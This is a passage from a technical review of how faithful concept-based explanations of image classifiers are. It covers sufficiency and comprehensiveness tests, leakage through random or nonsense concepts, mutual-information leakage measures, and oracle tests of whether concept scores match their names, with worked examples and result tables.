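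ELUDE's extra directions are useful for finding missing concepts. Images of castle-like buildings activated one of them most strongly, and another responded to bowling alleys. But ELUDE's first step, like any fitted layer, also gives attributes weight for whatever tends to occur with them.

### Keeping and removing the top concepts

Another kind of test measures how changing the concepts affects the output. A sufficiency test keeps only the concepts that the explanation ranks highest, and if the explanation is good, the prediction should stay the same. A comprehensiveness test removes those concepts, and the prediction should change. Both tests need a control, because removing any three concepts may affect the prediction.

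*Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* reports such a test on the 50,000 ImageNet validation images. The control used concepts chosen at random from those that supported the prediction. With nothing changed, MM-CBM's accuracy was 81.74%.

| Test | 1 concept | 2 concepts | 3 concepts | 5 concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the top ones | 47.44 | 70.73 | 79.16 | 81.72 |
| Keep random ones | 18.34 | 36.15 | 54.91 | 76.42 |
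| Remove the top ones | 59.91 | 31.62 | 12.87 | 3.86 |
| Remove random ones | 74.51 | 62.48 | 47.80 | 22.08 |

Three concepts preserve nearly all the accuracy, and the top concepts beat random ones in every comparison. On CUB, keeping the top three gave 72.59% accuracy, against 57.24% for random ones and 76.46% for the full model. The random control is demanding because a typical prediction has only about ten candidate concepts, so a random five will often include some of the top five.

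The results for five concepts are less informative than they look. MM-CBM sums only five products per class, so keeping the top five concepts leaves the winning class's logit unchanged. The removal test is also easy for any model that sums contributions, because removing the largest contributions to the winning class lowers its logit more than those of its rivals. These results confirm that MM-CBM's explanations describe MM-CBM, but the results do not describe CLIP. They also report accuracy on the true labels, whereas the top-five pruning test counted changed predictions.

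Testing an explanation of the original classifier requires editing the original feature vector and running the original decision layer on the result. With features (2, 1) and weights (3, 4), keeping only the first concept gives a logit of 6, and removing it gives 4. Editing earlier layers is riskier because the edited activations may be unlike any that the network normally produces, which alone could change the output.

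### When the tests disagree

Different tests of faithfulness can rank the same explanations in different orders. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three criteria for explanations that score input features. Infidelity is the average squared difference between the explanation's predicted change in output and the actual change when the input is altered. Sufficiency is the drop in output when only the top features remain, so lower is better. Comprehensiveness is the drop when the top features are removed, so higher is better.

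Their proof uses a model with four features that outputs 20 when all are present. Removing features 1, 2, 3 and 4 one at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. The table compares three explanations of this output. The last two criteria use only the top two features of each explanation.

| Explanation | Scores for the four features | Top two | Infidelity | Sufficiency | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
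| A | 12, 3, 2, 1 | 1 and 2 | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| B | 2, 4, 3, 1 | 2 and 3 | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| C | 2, 1, 4, 3 | 3 and 4 | 28 | 14 | **19** |

A different explanation scores best on each criterion. A perfectly predicts the effect of removing any one feature, but features 1 and 2 on their own give an output of only 1. B uses the pair that gives the highest output on its own, and C uses the pair whose removal lowers the output most.

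The features in this example interact, which cannot happen when a logit is a sum of concept contributions. For a single logit of that form, the contributions of the kept and removed concepts always add up to the whole logit, apart from the bias, so sufficiency and comprehensiveness rank any two sets of concepts the same way. In the example with features (2, 1), sufficiency is 4 and comprehensiveness is 6, which add up to 10.

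Infidelity can still give a different result from both. In the first section's bird photograph, the true contributions were 2.40 for the red bill, 0.80 for the black wings and −0.15 for the webbed feet. An explanation that gave 1.6, 1.7 and −0.15 would have a low infidelity but rank the wings above the bill. One that gave 24, 8 and −1.5 would rank the concepts correctly but make each contribution ten times too large. Which is better depends on whether the reader needs the order of the concepts or the sizes of their contributions.

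Shanklin and colleagues similarly argue that the criterion has to fit the use, because "faithful" leaves open what an explanation claims. An auditor who suspects that a skin-lesion classifier depends on a photographic artefact should test comprehensiveness by removing the artefact's concept and seeing whether the prediction changes. A hospital that wants to know whether the listed signs would be enough for the same diagnosis should test sufficiency. A developer who chose the criterion after seeing the results could report whichever one made the explanation look best.

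### High completeness without meaning

The completeness error allows any function of the concept scores, so a low error is easy to achieve. Suppose none of four photographs shows a red bill, and their "red bill" scores are 0.01, 0.02, 0.03 and 0.04. The original logits for some class are 7, −2, 5 and 0. A function that returns 7 for 0.01, −2 for 0.02 and so on recovers every logit, so the completeness error of this one concept is zero on these photographs. The same holds for any dataset in which each image has a different score, as nearly always happens when scores are continuous.

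Testing on new images exposes such a lookup table, because it has no sensible value for a score of 0.025. Limiting the function also helps. Yeh and colleagues used a small network and kept the rest of the classifier fixed. Kůr and colleagues compared the original decision layer with only two kinds of fitted head. But with enough concepts, even a linear head can recover the logits, and this is true even if the concepts are random directions. Completeness is most informative when the head is linear and each class can use only a few concepts.

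Agreement with the black-box model does not guarantee a correct explanation. *Challenges in Evaluating Explanation Methods for Static and Evolving Data* (Stefanowski, 2026) cites experiments by Riccardo Guidotti in which explanation methods failed to recover known reasons behind a model's decisions. Rule-based methods missed some conditions as the number of features grew, and feature-scoring methods gave some features the wrong weight.

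None of these calculations use the concepts' names. If someone swapped the labels "red bill" and "webbed feet" in a finished concept model, every prediction and contribution would keep its value. The agreement rate, logit error, completeness and ConceptSHAP values would therefore not change, even though the explanation would be wrong for every bird.

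## Why meaningless concepts can reach high accuracy

A concept model can match the original classifier closely even when its concepts mean nothing. Concept scores are graded numbers computed from the classifier's features, so they can carry information about the class that is unrelated to the concepts' names. This effect, called leakage, is easiest to see when the concepts are random directions in feature space. Random directions have no meaning, so any accuracy above guessing must come from leakage.

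### Copying a classifier with random directions

Suppose a classifier has two features, class weights of (3, 4) and no bias. Someone draws two random directions, (1, 1) and (1, −1), and calls them "pizza" and "violin". A linear layer that gives "pizza" a weight of 3.5 and "violin" a weight of −0.5 reproduces every logit, because 3.5 × (1, 1) − 0.5 × (1, −1) = (3, 4).

| Features | Original logit | "Pizza" contribution | "Violin" contribution | Sum |
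|---|---|---|---|---|
| (2, 1) | 10 | 3 × 3.5 = 10.5 | 1 × −0.5 = −0.5 | 10 |
| (1, 3) | 15 | 4 × 3.5 = 14 | −2 × −0.5 = 1 | 15 |

Fidelity is perfect and the contributions add up, but the explanation is nonsense.

With only one random direction, the result depends on which direction is drawn. A layer that uses only "pizza" can reproduce just the part of the class weights along (1, 1), which leaves out 2% of their squared length, while a layer that uses only "violin" leaves out 98%. The average is 50%.

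Srivastava and colleagues prove the general version. Let the features have $d$ entries, and let $w$ be the weights of any linear classifier on them. Draw $k$ directions whose entries are independent standard normal numbers, and let $E(k)$ be the smallest mean squared error with which a linear layer on the $k$ scores can imitate the classifier's logit, averaged over the draws. Then

$$E(k)\le\begin{cases}\lambda_{\max}\left(1-\dfrac{k}{d}\right)\lVert w\rVert_2^2 & \text{if } k<d\\[4pt] 0 & \text{if } k\ge d,\end{cases}$$

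where $\lambda_{\max}$ is the largest eigenvalue of the features' covariance matrix, which is their variance along the direction in which they vary most.

The proof treats a linear layer on the scores as a classifier on the features, with a weight vector $u$ that is a combination of the random directions. The layer's bias can cancel any constant difference between this classifier and the one with weights $w$. The remaining error is the variance of $(w-u)\cdot h$, where $h$ is the feature vector, and this is at most $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w-u\rVert^2$. The closest possible $u$ is the projection of $w$ onto the span of the $k$ directions. Normal random directions are equally likely to point any way, so their span is a random $k$-dimensional subspace, and the projection keeps on average a share $k/d$ of the squared length of $w$. Once $k$ reaches $d$, the directions span the whole feature space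 with probability one, and the layer can reproduce $w$ exactly.

For a network with 512 features and 128 random concepts, the bound is $0.75\,\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$. If the features vary equally in all directions, $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$ is the logit's variance and the bound is exact. Then 128 meaningless concepts account for a quarter of that variance, 384 for three quarters and 512 for all of it.

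The bound is loose because real features vary much more in some directions than in others. If the logit's variance is a tenth of $\lambda_{\max}\lVert w\rVert^2$, for example, always predicting the average logit gives an error below the bound when there are fewer than 461 random concepts. The actual error can be far lower than the bound because random directions mostly capture the largest variation.

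The theorem is about copying a classifier's logits, so it applies to fidelity as well as accuracy. When a model has as many concepts as features and a dense decision layer, its close agreement with the black-box model is not evidence that its concepts are meaningful.

### Why fewer directions can be enough

The bound reaches zero only at $k=d$, but the features of trained networks tend to lie near a surface with far fewer dimensions than the feature space. Schmalwasser and colleagues therefore argue that a modest number of random directions can be enough.

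Their exact result applies when the feature vectors lie in a linear subspace, so that each one can be written as $h=Uq$, where $U$ is a fixed matrix and $q$ has only $m$ entries. If the rows of $P$ are $K$ random directions, the concept scores are $PUq$. When $K\ge m$, these scores determine $q$ with probability one, and $q$ determines $h$. The new decision layer can therefore reconstruct the features and apply the original weights. For example, if 512 features lie in a 50-dimensional subspace, 50 random concepts reproduce every logit, although the bound above would allow 90% of its maximum error. In the two-feature example, if all inputs are multiples of (2, 1), the "pizza" concept is enough. Inputs (2, 1) and (4, 2) get scores of 3 and 6, and a weight of 10/3 returns the correct logits of 10 and 20.

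For a curved surface, Schmalwasser and colleagues rely on an earlier theorem about random projections. To preserve all distances on the surface within a relative error $\epsilon$, with probability $1-p$, the number of directions needed is of the order

$$\frac{m\,\log\!\big(dVR/(\tau\epsilon)\big)\,\log(1/p)}{\epsilon^2},$$

where $V$ is the surface's volume, $R$ describes how regularly points can cover it, and $1/\tau$ limits its curvature. The number grows in proportion to $m$ but only with the logarithm of $d$. However, preserving distances does not make the logit a linear function of the scores. Recovering it may take a nonlinear classifier, whereas most concept models end in a linear layer. The argument is therefore strongest for features that are nearly flat.

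Schmalwasser and colleagues also tested random concept layers on CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100, CUB and a synthetic dataset. As they added random directions, accuracy approached that of a classifier without a bottleneck, and a linear decoder reconstructed the original features more accurately. Post-hoc CBMs with real concepts did only slightly better than layers with the same number of random directions.

### Random words and random baselines

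Random words can work in the same way. Yan and colleagues, who built LM4CV, reported in 2023 that replacing the concepts with random words gave similar accuracy when the concept bank was large enough. According to De Santis and colleagues, this study and a related one from 2024 found that around half as many concepts as features was enough, with a dense decision layer. CLIP's text encoder doesn't turn words into random vectors, but the vectors for a few hundred unrelated words can still span most of the feature space. *Concept Flow Models* (Wang and Paschke, 2026) gives the example of a model that recognises cats partly by "body paint" and "doors".

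A random baseline shows how much of a model's accuracy depends on meaningful concepts. Srivastava and colleagues built one by replacing the trained concept layer with random weights and fitting the usual sparse decision layer on top. The table gives accuracy in per cent at an NEC of 5, meaning an average of five nonzero weights per class.

| Dataset and backbone | Random directions | Label-Free CBM | VLG-CBM |
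|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, CLIP ResNet-50 | 67.55 | 84.05 | 88.55 |
| CIFAR-100, CLIP ResNet-50 | 29.52 | 56.52 | 65.73 |
| ImageNet, CLIP ResNet-50 | 18.04 | 52.88 | 59.74 |
| ImageNet, ResNet-50 | 41.49 | 60.30 | 73.15 |
| CUB, CLIP ResNet-50 | 25.37 | 31.35 | 60.38 |
| CUB, ResNet-18 trained on CUB | 68.91 | 53.51 | 75.79 |

In the last row, random directions beat Label-Free CBM by 15 points and came within eight points of the original network's 76.70%. This is probably mostly because the backbone had already learned to separate the same 200 species. Its features are likely to cluster by species, in which case even a random direction separates some species from others. With a CLIP backbone, which was not trained on that task, random directions reached only 25.37% on the same birds.

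The random baseline's lead over Label-Free CBM may also come partly from its larger bank of 512 directions, more than twice the size of Label-Free CBM's usual bank for CUB. The comparison shows that Label-Free CBM's accuracy on these birds is not evidence that its concepts are correct. They may still be correct, since a correct concept can be a poor guide to the species.

LM4CV scored below the random baseline on all four datasets with a CLIP backbone, including 3.63% on CUB. It has a dense layer, so an NEC of 5 leaves it with five concepts in total for all 200 species.

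### Limiting each class to a few concepts

The theorem assumes that each class can use every random direction. Srivastava and colleagues therefore recommend comparing models at a small NEC. With five directions fixed in advance and 512 features, the bound is 99% of its maximum. A sparse layer can do better than that because it chooses the five most useful directions for each class, out of about 290 billion possible sets, which the theorem does not cover.

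The experiments partly support the recommendation. On CIFAR-10, random directions averaged 77.45% accuracy over six NEC levels from 5 to 30 and fell to 67.55% at NEC 5, while VLG-CBM stayed at about 88.6%. A small NEC therefore separates the two models better than a large one. Some leakage remains, though, because 67.55% is far above the 10% expected from guessing.

In 2026, De Santis and colleagues showed that the limit can fail completely when the labels contain the class. They rebuilt VLG-CBM for CUB with nonsense concepts such as "bird pizza", made by putting "bird" in front of random English words of three to eight letters. The prefix made the object detector more likely to find something. They kept the number of concepts per species and the rest of the procedure the same. The model was nearly as accurate as the black-box model at an NCC of about 1.5, so one or two nonsense concepts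 accounted for 95% of a typical logit.

Meaningless concepts can reach high accuracy because of class-conditioned labelling, in which VLG-CBM's detector looks for a phrase only in images of the classes that list it. Suppose "bird pizza" is on one tern species' list, and the detector mistakenly finds it in 20 of that species' 30 training photographs. Photographs of the other 199 species count as negative examples, so the concept layer predicts these labels best by recognising the tern. The decision layer can then identify the species from that score alone, so limiting the number of concepts can't prevent the problem.

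The random directions in Srivastava and colleagues' baseline did not pass through the detector, so they got no class information from its labels. VLG-CBM's 21-point lead over this baseline on CIFAR-10 therefore combines the value of its concepts with the value of those labels, and the experiment cannot separate the two. A fairer control puts meaningless words through the same labelling and training as the real concepts.

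De Santis and colleagues then had the detector look for every phrase in every image. Accuracy on CUB dropped substantially with both real and random words, and again depended on the number of concepts. Real concepts beat random words only slightly, and only at a low NCC. M-CBM, whose concepts come from the network's own features, did clearly better than its random-word version at an NCC of 3 to 5, but no better from 10 upwards. Limiting the number of concepts is therefore still useful once the labels no longer contain the class.

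A classifier can also stay accurate when its concept scores get worse, if leakage makes up the difference. When De Santis and colleagues replaced GPT-4.1 with an open-source model, M-CBM lost only about two points of accuracy on CUB but 15 on ImageNet. Yet the average ROC-AUC of its concept scores fell similarly on both, from about 90% to 74.49% on CUB and 70.97% on ImageNet. They suggest that CUB is more prone to leakage because separating 200 bird species takes less information than separating ImageNet's 1,000 classes.

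### Measuring leakage with mutual information

Random baselines test a whole model, but they do not show which concepts leak. *Towards Faithful Multimodal Concept Bottleneck Models* (Moreau, Pineau Ferrand and colleagues, 2026) uses two measures from earlier work on image models. Both are based on mutual information, $I(a;b)$, the amount by which knowing $a$ reduces uncertainty about $b$. Entropy, $H(a)$, is the uncertainty about $a$ before anything else is known.

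Let $c_i$ be the true label of concept $i$, $s_i$ the model's score for it, and $y$ the class. Concept-task leakage is the extra information that the score carries about the class, compared with the true label:

$$\mathrm{CTL}_i=\frac{\max\{0,\;I(s_i;y)-I(c_i;y)\}}{H(y)}.$$

Inter-concept leakage is the extra information that two scores carry about each other:

$$\mathrm{ICL}_{ij}=\frac{\max\{0,\;I(s_i;s_j)-I(c_i;c_j)\}}{\sqrt{H(s_i)}\,\sqrt{H(s_j)}}.$$

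Four equally common species show how this works. Identifying one of four species takes two bits, so $H(y)=2$.

| Species | Red bill: label | Red bill: score | Webbed feet: label | Webbed feet: score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 |
| B | 1 | 0.8 | 0 | 0.2 |
| C | 0 | 0.2 | 1 | 0.8 |
| D | 0 | 0.1 | 0 | 0.1 |

The label "red bill" narrows four species to two, so it gives one bit of information about the species. The red-bill score has a different value for each species, so it gives two bits, and its concept-task leakage is (2 − 1)/2 = 0.5. The two labels are independent, but each score determines the species and therefore the other score. Their inter-concept leakage is (2 − 0)/2 = 1, the highest value possible here. Both scores are still on the correct side of 0.5 for every bird, so both would have 100% concept accuracy.

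Schmalwasser and colleagues confirmed on synthetic pictures of coloured shapes that a perfectly accurate concept layer can leak. Their concept layer made no errors on the concept labels, but when they trained the decision layer in the usual way, the model scored 0.56 on a published leakage measure, where 0 means no leakage. A model can therefore have either fault, leakage or wrong concept scores, without the other.

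Moreau and colleagues applied the measures to a model that classifies news articles from an abstract and a photograph. It reached 98.1% accuracy, compared with 98.5% for a fine-tuned CLIP model without concepts. Concepts that the model detected poorly leaked more class information, and concepts with high concept-task leakage also tended to have high inter-concept leakage. The "true" concept labels were similarity scores from CLIP and a sentence encoder, so they may already contain class information.

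Both measures are also limited for class-conditioned labelling because they count only the information a score carries beyond its label. If "bird pizza" is labelled as present in photographs of one tern and nowhere else, the label already identifies the tern, and a score that copies it has no leakage by these formulas. The measures also evaluate concepts only one at a time or in pairs, so they can miss class information that appears only when several scores are combined.

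### Adding a leakage penalty to training

Moreau and colleagues turn concept-task leakage into a training loss. Counting how often scores fall into bins would give gradient descent nothing to work with, so they estimate the distribution of each score with a smooth curve. For each concept, the loss is

$$\frac{\big(\hat I(s_i;y)-\hat I(c_i;y)\big)^2}{H(y)^2},$$

where $\hat I$ is the smooth estimate of mutual information. The square also penalises a score that carries less class information than its label. The other terms of the loss reward correct classes and correct concept scores.

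Moreau and colleagues also replace the decision layer's weights with curves. Each concept's effect on a class becomes a learned function of its score, made of straight segments, and the model still adds these effects together. This flexibility means the concept scores need not be distorted to suit a linear layer. They report that the resulting model, f-CBM, matched fine-tuned black-box models in accuracy and leaked much less than ordinary concept models. The explanation is longer, though, because a reader has to study a curve for each concept and class instead of a single weight.

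Another approach limits what each score can contain. Almudévar, Hernández-Lobato and Ortega (2025), in *There Was Never a Bottleneck in Concept Bottleneck Models*, point out that ordinary training rewards a score for predicting its concept but does not stop it from carrying anything else. Their Minimal CBM pulls each score towards a fixed value that depends only on the concept's label, 3 for present and −3 for absent, and adds random noise to the scores during training. For one concept and one image, the penalty is

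$$\frac{\gamma}{2}\,(s-t)^2 ,$$

where $s$ is the score before noise, $t$ is the target of 3 or −3, and $\gamma$ sets the strength. In the four-species example, species A and B would both have red-bill scores near 3. The noise would then hide the small difference between them.

To measure what remains, Almudévar and colleagues left some known attributes out of the concept list. They tested how much the scores helped a small classifier predict those attributes, beyond what it could predict from the listed concepts' true labels alone. The table gives this gain as a percentage of the uncertainty about the missing attributes, for an ordinary CBM and for Minimal CBM at its strongest setting. Shapes3D and MPI3D are image datasets of simple objects.

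| Dataset | Leaked information: ordinary | Leaked information: minimal | Class accuracy: ordinary | Class accuracy: minimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D | 18.1 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 30.1 |
| MPI3D | 28.1 | 0.0 | 99.9 | 24.9 |
| CIFAR-10 | 18.5 | 17.6 | 73.8 | 70.5 |
| CUB | 3.8 | 2.4 | 77.6 | 73.5 |
| AwA2 | 1.4 | 0.7 | 91.1 | 88.7 |

The Shapes3D result shows how severe leakage can be. The task was to name an object's shape from concepts describing its colour and size, which reveal almost nothing about shape. The ordinary concept model still reached 100% accuracy, while Minimal CBM scored 30.1%, close to the 25% expected from guessing among four shapes. The ordinary model's concept scores also held information about the object's orientation, which was irrelevant to the task, and Minimal CBM removed that too.

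The method achieved less on photographs. Leaked information barely changed on CIFAR-10, and the error margins on CUB overlap (3.8 ± 0.8 against 2.4 ± 1.0). Average concept accuracy on CUB fell only from 96.3% to 95.8%, so the four-point drop in class accuracy probably comes mostly from removing leakage. The user also has to choose $\gamma$ without measuring the leak directly, because outside an experiment nobody has labels for the missing attributes.

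Passing only yes-or-no concept predictions to the decision layer is a simpler way to discard the extra detail. In the four-species example, rounding the scores to 0 or 1 removes all the leakage. Almudévar and colleagues tested two such models, and both scored 29.7% on Shapes3D. On CUB they reached 75.5% and 73.5%, similar to Minimal CBM. Their underlying scores leaked about as much as an ordinary model's (3.9 and 3.6 on CUB), so an explanation that shows those scores could still mislead.

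All these methods rely on correct concept labels. With class-conditioned labels, Minimal CBM would pull the "bird pizza" score to 3 for one tern and to −3 for most other birds, and rounding would also keep that distinction. f-CBM and Minimal CBM also change the network during training, so they suit someone who wants a new, more readable classifier. An auditor would still have to check how well the retrained model matches the old one.

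### Splitting the decision into a tree

Wang and Paschke's models need no concept labels and leave CLIP frozen. They replace the single list of concepts with a tree of short lists. To build the tree, the method averages CLIP's image vectors for each class, then repeatedly merges the most similar classes into groups until one group at the top contains every class. A language model proposes concepts for each class. At each branching point, a lasso selects the most useful concepts from those proposed for the classes beneath it.

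Each branching point scores an image on its own concepts and turns the scores into a probability for each branch. A class's probability is the product of the probabilities along its path, multiplied by a learned correction. With eight classes in a balanced two-way tree and five concepts at each of the seven branching points, the bank has 35 concepts, but each class's path uses only 15. If "doors" appears only at a branching point for vehicles, it cannot help distinguish a cat from a dog.

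Wang and Paschke report that their models match the accuracy of flat concept models with fewer concepts per prediction, and that random concepts raise accuracy less than they do in a flat model. But the scores at each branching point are still CLIP similarities, which can contain information that the concept phrases don't describe. Separating two groups of classes also takes less information than separating a thousand classes, so a few meaningless concepts might be enough at an easy branching point. Unlike in a flat model, no single list of contributions adds up to the class's score, because contributions add up only within a branching point and the final probability is a product over several of them.

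## Testing whether a concept matches its name

The direct way to test a concept is to compare its scores with human labels that record whether the property is present in each image. Class accuracy cannot replace this test, because a fitted decision layer can compensate even for a reversed score. For example, if a "red bill" score rose as the bill got less red, the layer would give red-billed species a negative weight for it and classify them as well as if the score were correct.

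### Replacing the decision layer with the true rule

Schmalwasser and colleagues ran such a check on Elements, a synthetic dataset whose objects have a known shape, colour and texture. They trained a small network on images with several objects and froze it. The concept models built on this network then classified new images of a single object, such as a red striped square, into 36 classes.

The test uses two predictions from each model's concept scores. One comes from the usual decision layer, fitted to the scores. The other comes from an oracle rule that maps true concepts to classes. For example, an object is a red striped square if "red", "striped" and "square" are all present. The oracle rule is fixed, so it works only if each score measures the concept it is named after.

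Some models learned their concepts from example images taken from the task itself or from three other sources. Others learned from labels that pretrained models gave to the task images. As a control, one model learned from the true labels with a random 25% of them flipped.

| Source of the concepts | Concept accuracy on the task | Class accuracy, learned layer | Class accuracy, oracle rule |
|---|---|---|---|
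| Images from the task | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| Several objects, all with the concept | 0.70 | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Several objects, at least one with the concept | 0.89 | 1.00 | 0.85 |
| Visually different images, such as abstract patterns | 0.77 | 1.00 | 0.21 |
| True labels, 25% flipped at random | 0.98 | 1.00 | 0.98 |
| CLIP similarity scores | 0.56 | 0.99 | 0.54 |
| DINOv3 similarity scores | 0.58 | 1.00 | 0.78 |
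| Grounding DINO detections | 0.85 | 1.00 | 0.04 |

The learned layer scored 0.99 or 1.00 in every row, so the accuracy developers usually report would not distinguish good concepts from bad ones. The oracle rule's accuracy fell to 0.21 with concepts from visually different images and to 0.04 with the detector's labels, compared with 0.03 for guessing.

The last row also shows that average concept accuracy can be misleading. The detector-trained model got 85% of its concept judgments right but identified almost no objects. Each object has only one shape, one colour and one texture, so most concepts are absent from any image, and Grounding DINO often missed those that were present. If three of ten concepts were present, a model that always answered "absent" would be right 70% of the time without identifying any objects.

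In the second row, concept accuracy is only 0.70 but the oracle rule reaches 0.99. The learned directions there were almost parallel to the true ones (cosine similarity 0.97), so the scores probably ranked images correctly but crossed the cutoff in the wrong place.

Comparing directions can also mislead. The model trained on randomly flipped labels learned directions with a cosine similarity of only 0.02 to the true ones, yet 98% of its concept judgments were correct. Two very different directions can give images similar scores if the features vary along few dimensions.

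Schmalwasser and colleagues attribute the detector's failure to the images, which show geometric shapes on white backgrounds, unlike the photographs it learned from. The 0.04 result therefore shows that a learned layer can hide a near-total failure, but not how often detectors fail on photographs.

### Concept images that differ from the task

One cause of wrong concepts is covariate shift, where the images used to learn a concept look different from those of the task although the concept means the same in both. Schmalwasser and colleagues bound its effect with a result from the theory of domain adaptation:

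$$J_{\text{task}}\;\le\;J_{\text{aux}}+\tfrac12\,\hat d+\Omega+\lambda .$$

$J_{\text{task}}$ is the average absolute error of the concept scores on the task images, and $J_{\text{aux}}$ is the same error on the images used to learn the concepts. The divergence $\hat d$ measures how easily the two sets can be told apart in feature space. $\Omega$ accounts for the limited number of samples. $\lambda$ is the lowest combined error that any single concept rule could reach on both sets, and it is treated as negligible because the concept's meaning does not change.

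To estimate $\hat d$, they train a simple classifier to guess which set an image's features came from. If its error rate is $\epsilon$, then $\hat d\approx 2(1-2\epsilon)$. A classifier that is wrong half the time gives a divergence of 0, while one that is wrong 10% of the time gives 1.6, which adds 0.8 to the bound. Since the error of a score between 0 and 1 cannot exceed 1, a bound this large guarantees almost nothing.

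The divergence is more useful for ranking sets of concept images. Its correlation with the actual change in concept error was above 0.9 across pairs of the four sets of Elements images. On CUB, with concepts learned from either CUB or Broden photographs, the correlation was above 0.85, though comparing only two image sources is a weak test. The divergence requires no concept labels for the task images, so an auditor could compute it before relying on a concept bank like the one post-hoc CBMs took from Broden.

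Drawing a concept's positive and negative examples from different datasets is common and can make the problem worse. In the CUB test, the positive examples came from Broden and the negative examples from CUB, to imitate a developer who has no positive examples from the task. A separator trained on Broden beaks and beakless CUB images may partly learn to tell the two datasets apart.

### Label errors that follow the features

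Labelling the task images with a vision-language model or detector avoids the shift but introduces wrong labels. Let $c_i^*(x)$ be the true label of concept $i$, $\tilde c_i(x)$ the supplied label, $\hat c_i(x)$ the concept layer's prediction and $h_j(x)$ the value of feature $j$. For a linear concept layer with a standard loss, the gradient of the loss on the true labels is proportional to

$$\mathbb E\big[(\hat c_i-c_i^*)\,h_j\big]=\mathbb E\big[(\hat c_i-\tilde c_i)\,h_j\big]+\mathbb E\big[(\tilde c_i-c_i^*)\,h_j\big].$$

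Once training has fitted the layer to the supplied labels, the first term on the right is zero, leaving only the average product of label error and feature. If this average is zero for every feature, the layer is also the best fit to the true labels, even though some supplied labels are wrong.

Suppose a labeller marks "boat" whenever it sees water, and the network has one feature for hulls and one for water:

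| Photograph | Hull | Water | True label | Supplied label | Error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boat on a lake | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Boat on a trailer | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | −1 |
| Empty lake | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | +1 |
| Empty road | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The average product of error and feature is −0.25 for the hull and +0.25 for the water. The fitted "boat" direction therefore gives too much weight to water and too little to hulls, which have zero weight in this example.

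Random errors do much less harm. When 25% of the labels are flipped at random, the average label is 0.75 for images with the concept and 0.25 for images without it. A layer fitted to many such labels learns scores near 0.75 and 0.25 instead of 1 and 0, and a cutoff of 0.5 still separates the two groups. This is why the control model matched only 75% of its noisy training labels but 98% of the true ones.

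Schmalwasser and colleagues say the result holds because random errors are unrelated to the features and cancel out. This is not quite exact, because flips lower the average label when the concept is present and raise it when the concept is absent, so the errors depend on the concept. They mostly shrink the scores towards the middle, without favouring a misleading cue such as water. At a flip rate of 50%, the two averages would be equal and the layer could learn nothing.

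The average absolute correlation between a labeller's errors and the features measures how systematic those errors are. On Elements, it was 0.142 for Grounding DINO, 0.152 for CLIP and 0.155 for DINOv3, which favours Grounding DINO. But the oracle rule reached 0.04, 0.54 and 0.78 with these labellers, the opposite order. The measure is therefore a poor guide to which labeller to use, though it may still show that a problem exists. On 50 CUB attributes, the errors of all three labellers correlated with the features, while 40% random noise showed no such pattern. The measure also requires the true labels, and labellers are used because those are missing.

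### Replacing the scores with true values

The oracle test changes the rule but keeps the concept scores, while the reverse experiment keeps the rule and replaces the scores with true concept values, as a person does when correcting a concept model. Skirzyński, Cheon and colleagues (2026) ran this reverse experiment in *Measuring What Matters*, using pictures of two fictional types of robot. Each robot has nine body parts with two variants each, and a known rule assigns its type based on these parts. A network without concepts classified 88% of the robots correctly.

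| Concepts | Accuracy with the model's own scores | Accuracy after correction with true values |
|---|---|---|
| Those in the true rule, correctly labelled | 84.5% | 92.0% |
| Those an annotator would list from the training images | 77.6% | 85.7% |
| The same list, labelled by CLIP | 71.9% | 53.6% |

Replacing the concept predictions with their true values reduced the accuracy of the model that used CLIP's labels almost to that of guessing between two types. Rounding the model's own concept predictions to 0 or 1 caused a similar drop, so its decision layer had relied on fine detail in the scores (leakage). Any correction to the scores removes that detail.

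The middle row shows that a set of correct concepts can also be incomplete. Annotators who saw only six of the ten foot shapes in training would list only those six, but 40% of the test robots had one of the other four. Even with every listed concept corrected, the model classified 77% of those robots correctly, compared with 92% of the rest.

In a second benchmark, models check Sudoku boards using 27 concepts, one for each row, column and block. Reducing the image resolution made each concept detector only a few points less accurate, but the share of boards with at least one wrong concept rose from a quarter to more than half.

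### Expert labels against labels from foundation models

When Debole and colleagues compared models on the same expert concepts, they also found that the concept labels supplied by pretrained models varied widely in quality. On Shapes3D, the best labeller was CLIP, with 32% precision (the share of concepts it marked that were present) and 30% recall (the share of present concepts that it marked). The multimodal model LLaVA reached 69% precision and 67% recall on CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs, and Grounding DINO reached 97% and 90% on CUB.

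The CUB figures may be misleadingly high. If the detector searched only for attributes listed for the image's species, as in the original VLG-CBM, high precision against species-wide labels would be nearly guaranteed.

The table gives the F1 score for class prediction, followed by the score for concept prediction.

| Dataset and task | Human labels | Label-Free CBM | VLG-CBM |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shapes3D: is the object a red pill? | 0.99 / 0.99 | 0.96 / 0.31 | 0.52 / 0.24 |
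| CelebA: gender recorded for the person | 0.95 / 0.75 | 0.99 / 0.41 | 0.98 / 0.32 |
| CUB: bird species | 0.69 / 0.91 | 0.68 / 0.25 | 0.60 / 0.79 |

On CelebA, both models with machine labels predicted the class better than the model with human labels, although their concepts were much worse. On CUB, Label-Free CBM classified species better than VLG-CBM, although its concepts were far less accurate.

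Debole and colleagues describe the concept scores as areas under the ROC curve, where guessing gives 0.5. An average of 0.25 over 112 attributes would then mean that the model usually ranks images the wrong way round, which is hard to believe. The scores look more like areas under a precision-recall curve, where guessing gives roughly the share of images that have the concept. Either way, the ranking of the models is informative, but the absolute values are not.

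They also tested whether each score tracks a single concept. For learned score $i$, let $P_{ij}$ be the share of its predictive value that goes to true concept $j$, out of $k$ concepts. Its disentanglement is

$$D_i=1+\sum_{j=1}^{k}P_{ij}\log_k P_{ij}.$$

A score that helps predict only one concept gets 1. With four concepts, a score that helps predict two equally well gets 0.5, and one that helps predict all four equally well gets 0. On CUB, the average was 0.75 with human labels, 0.60 for VLG-CBM and 0.19 for Label-Free CBM. Real properties occur together, so even a perfect set of scores might not reach 1.

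### Bird photographs and their labels

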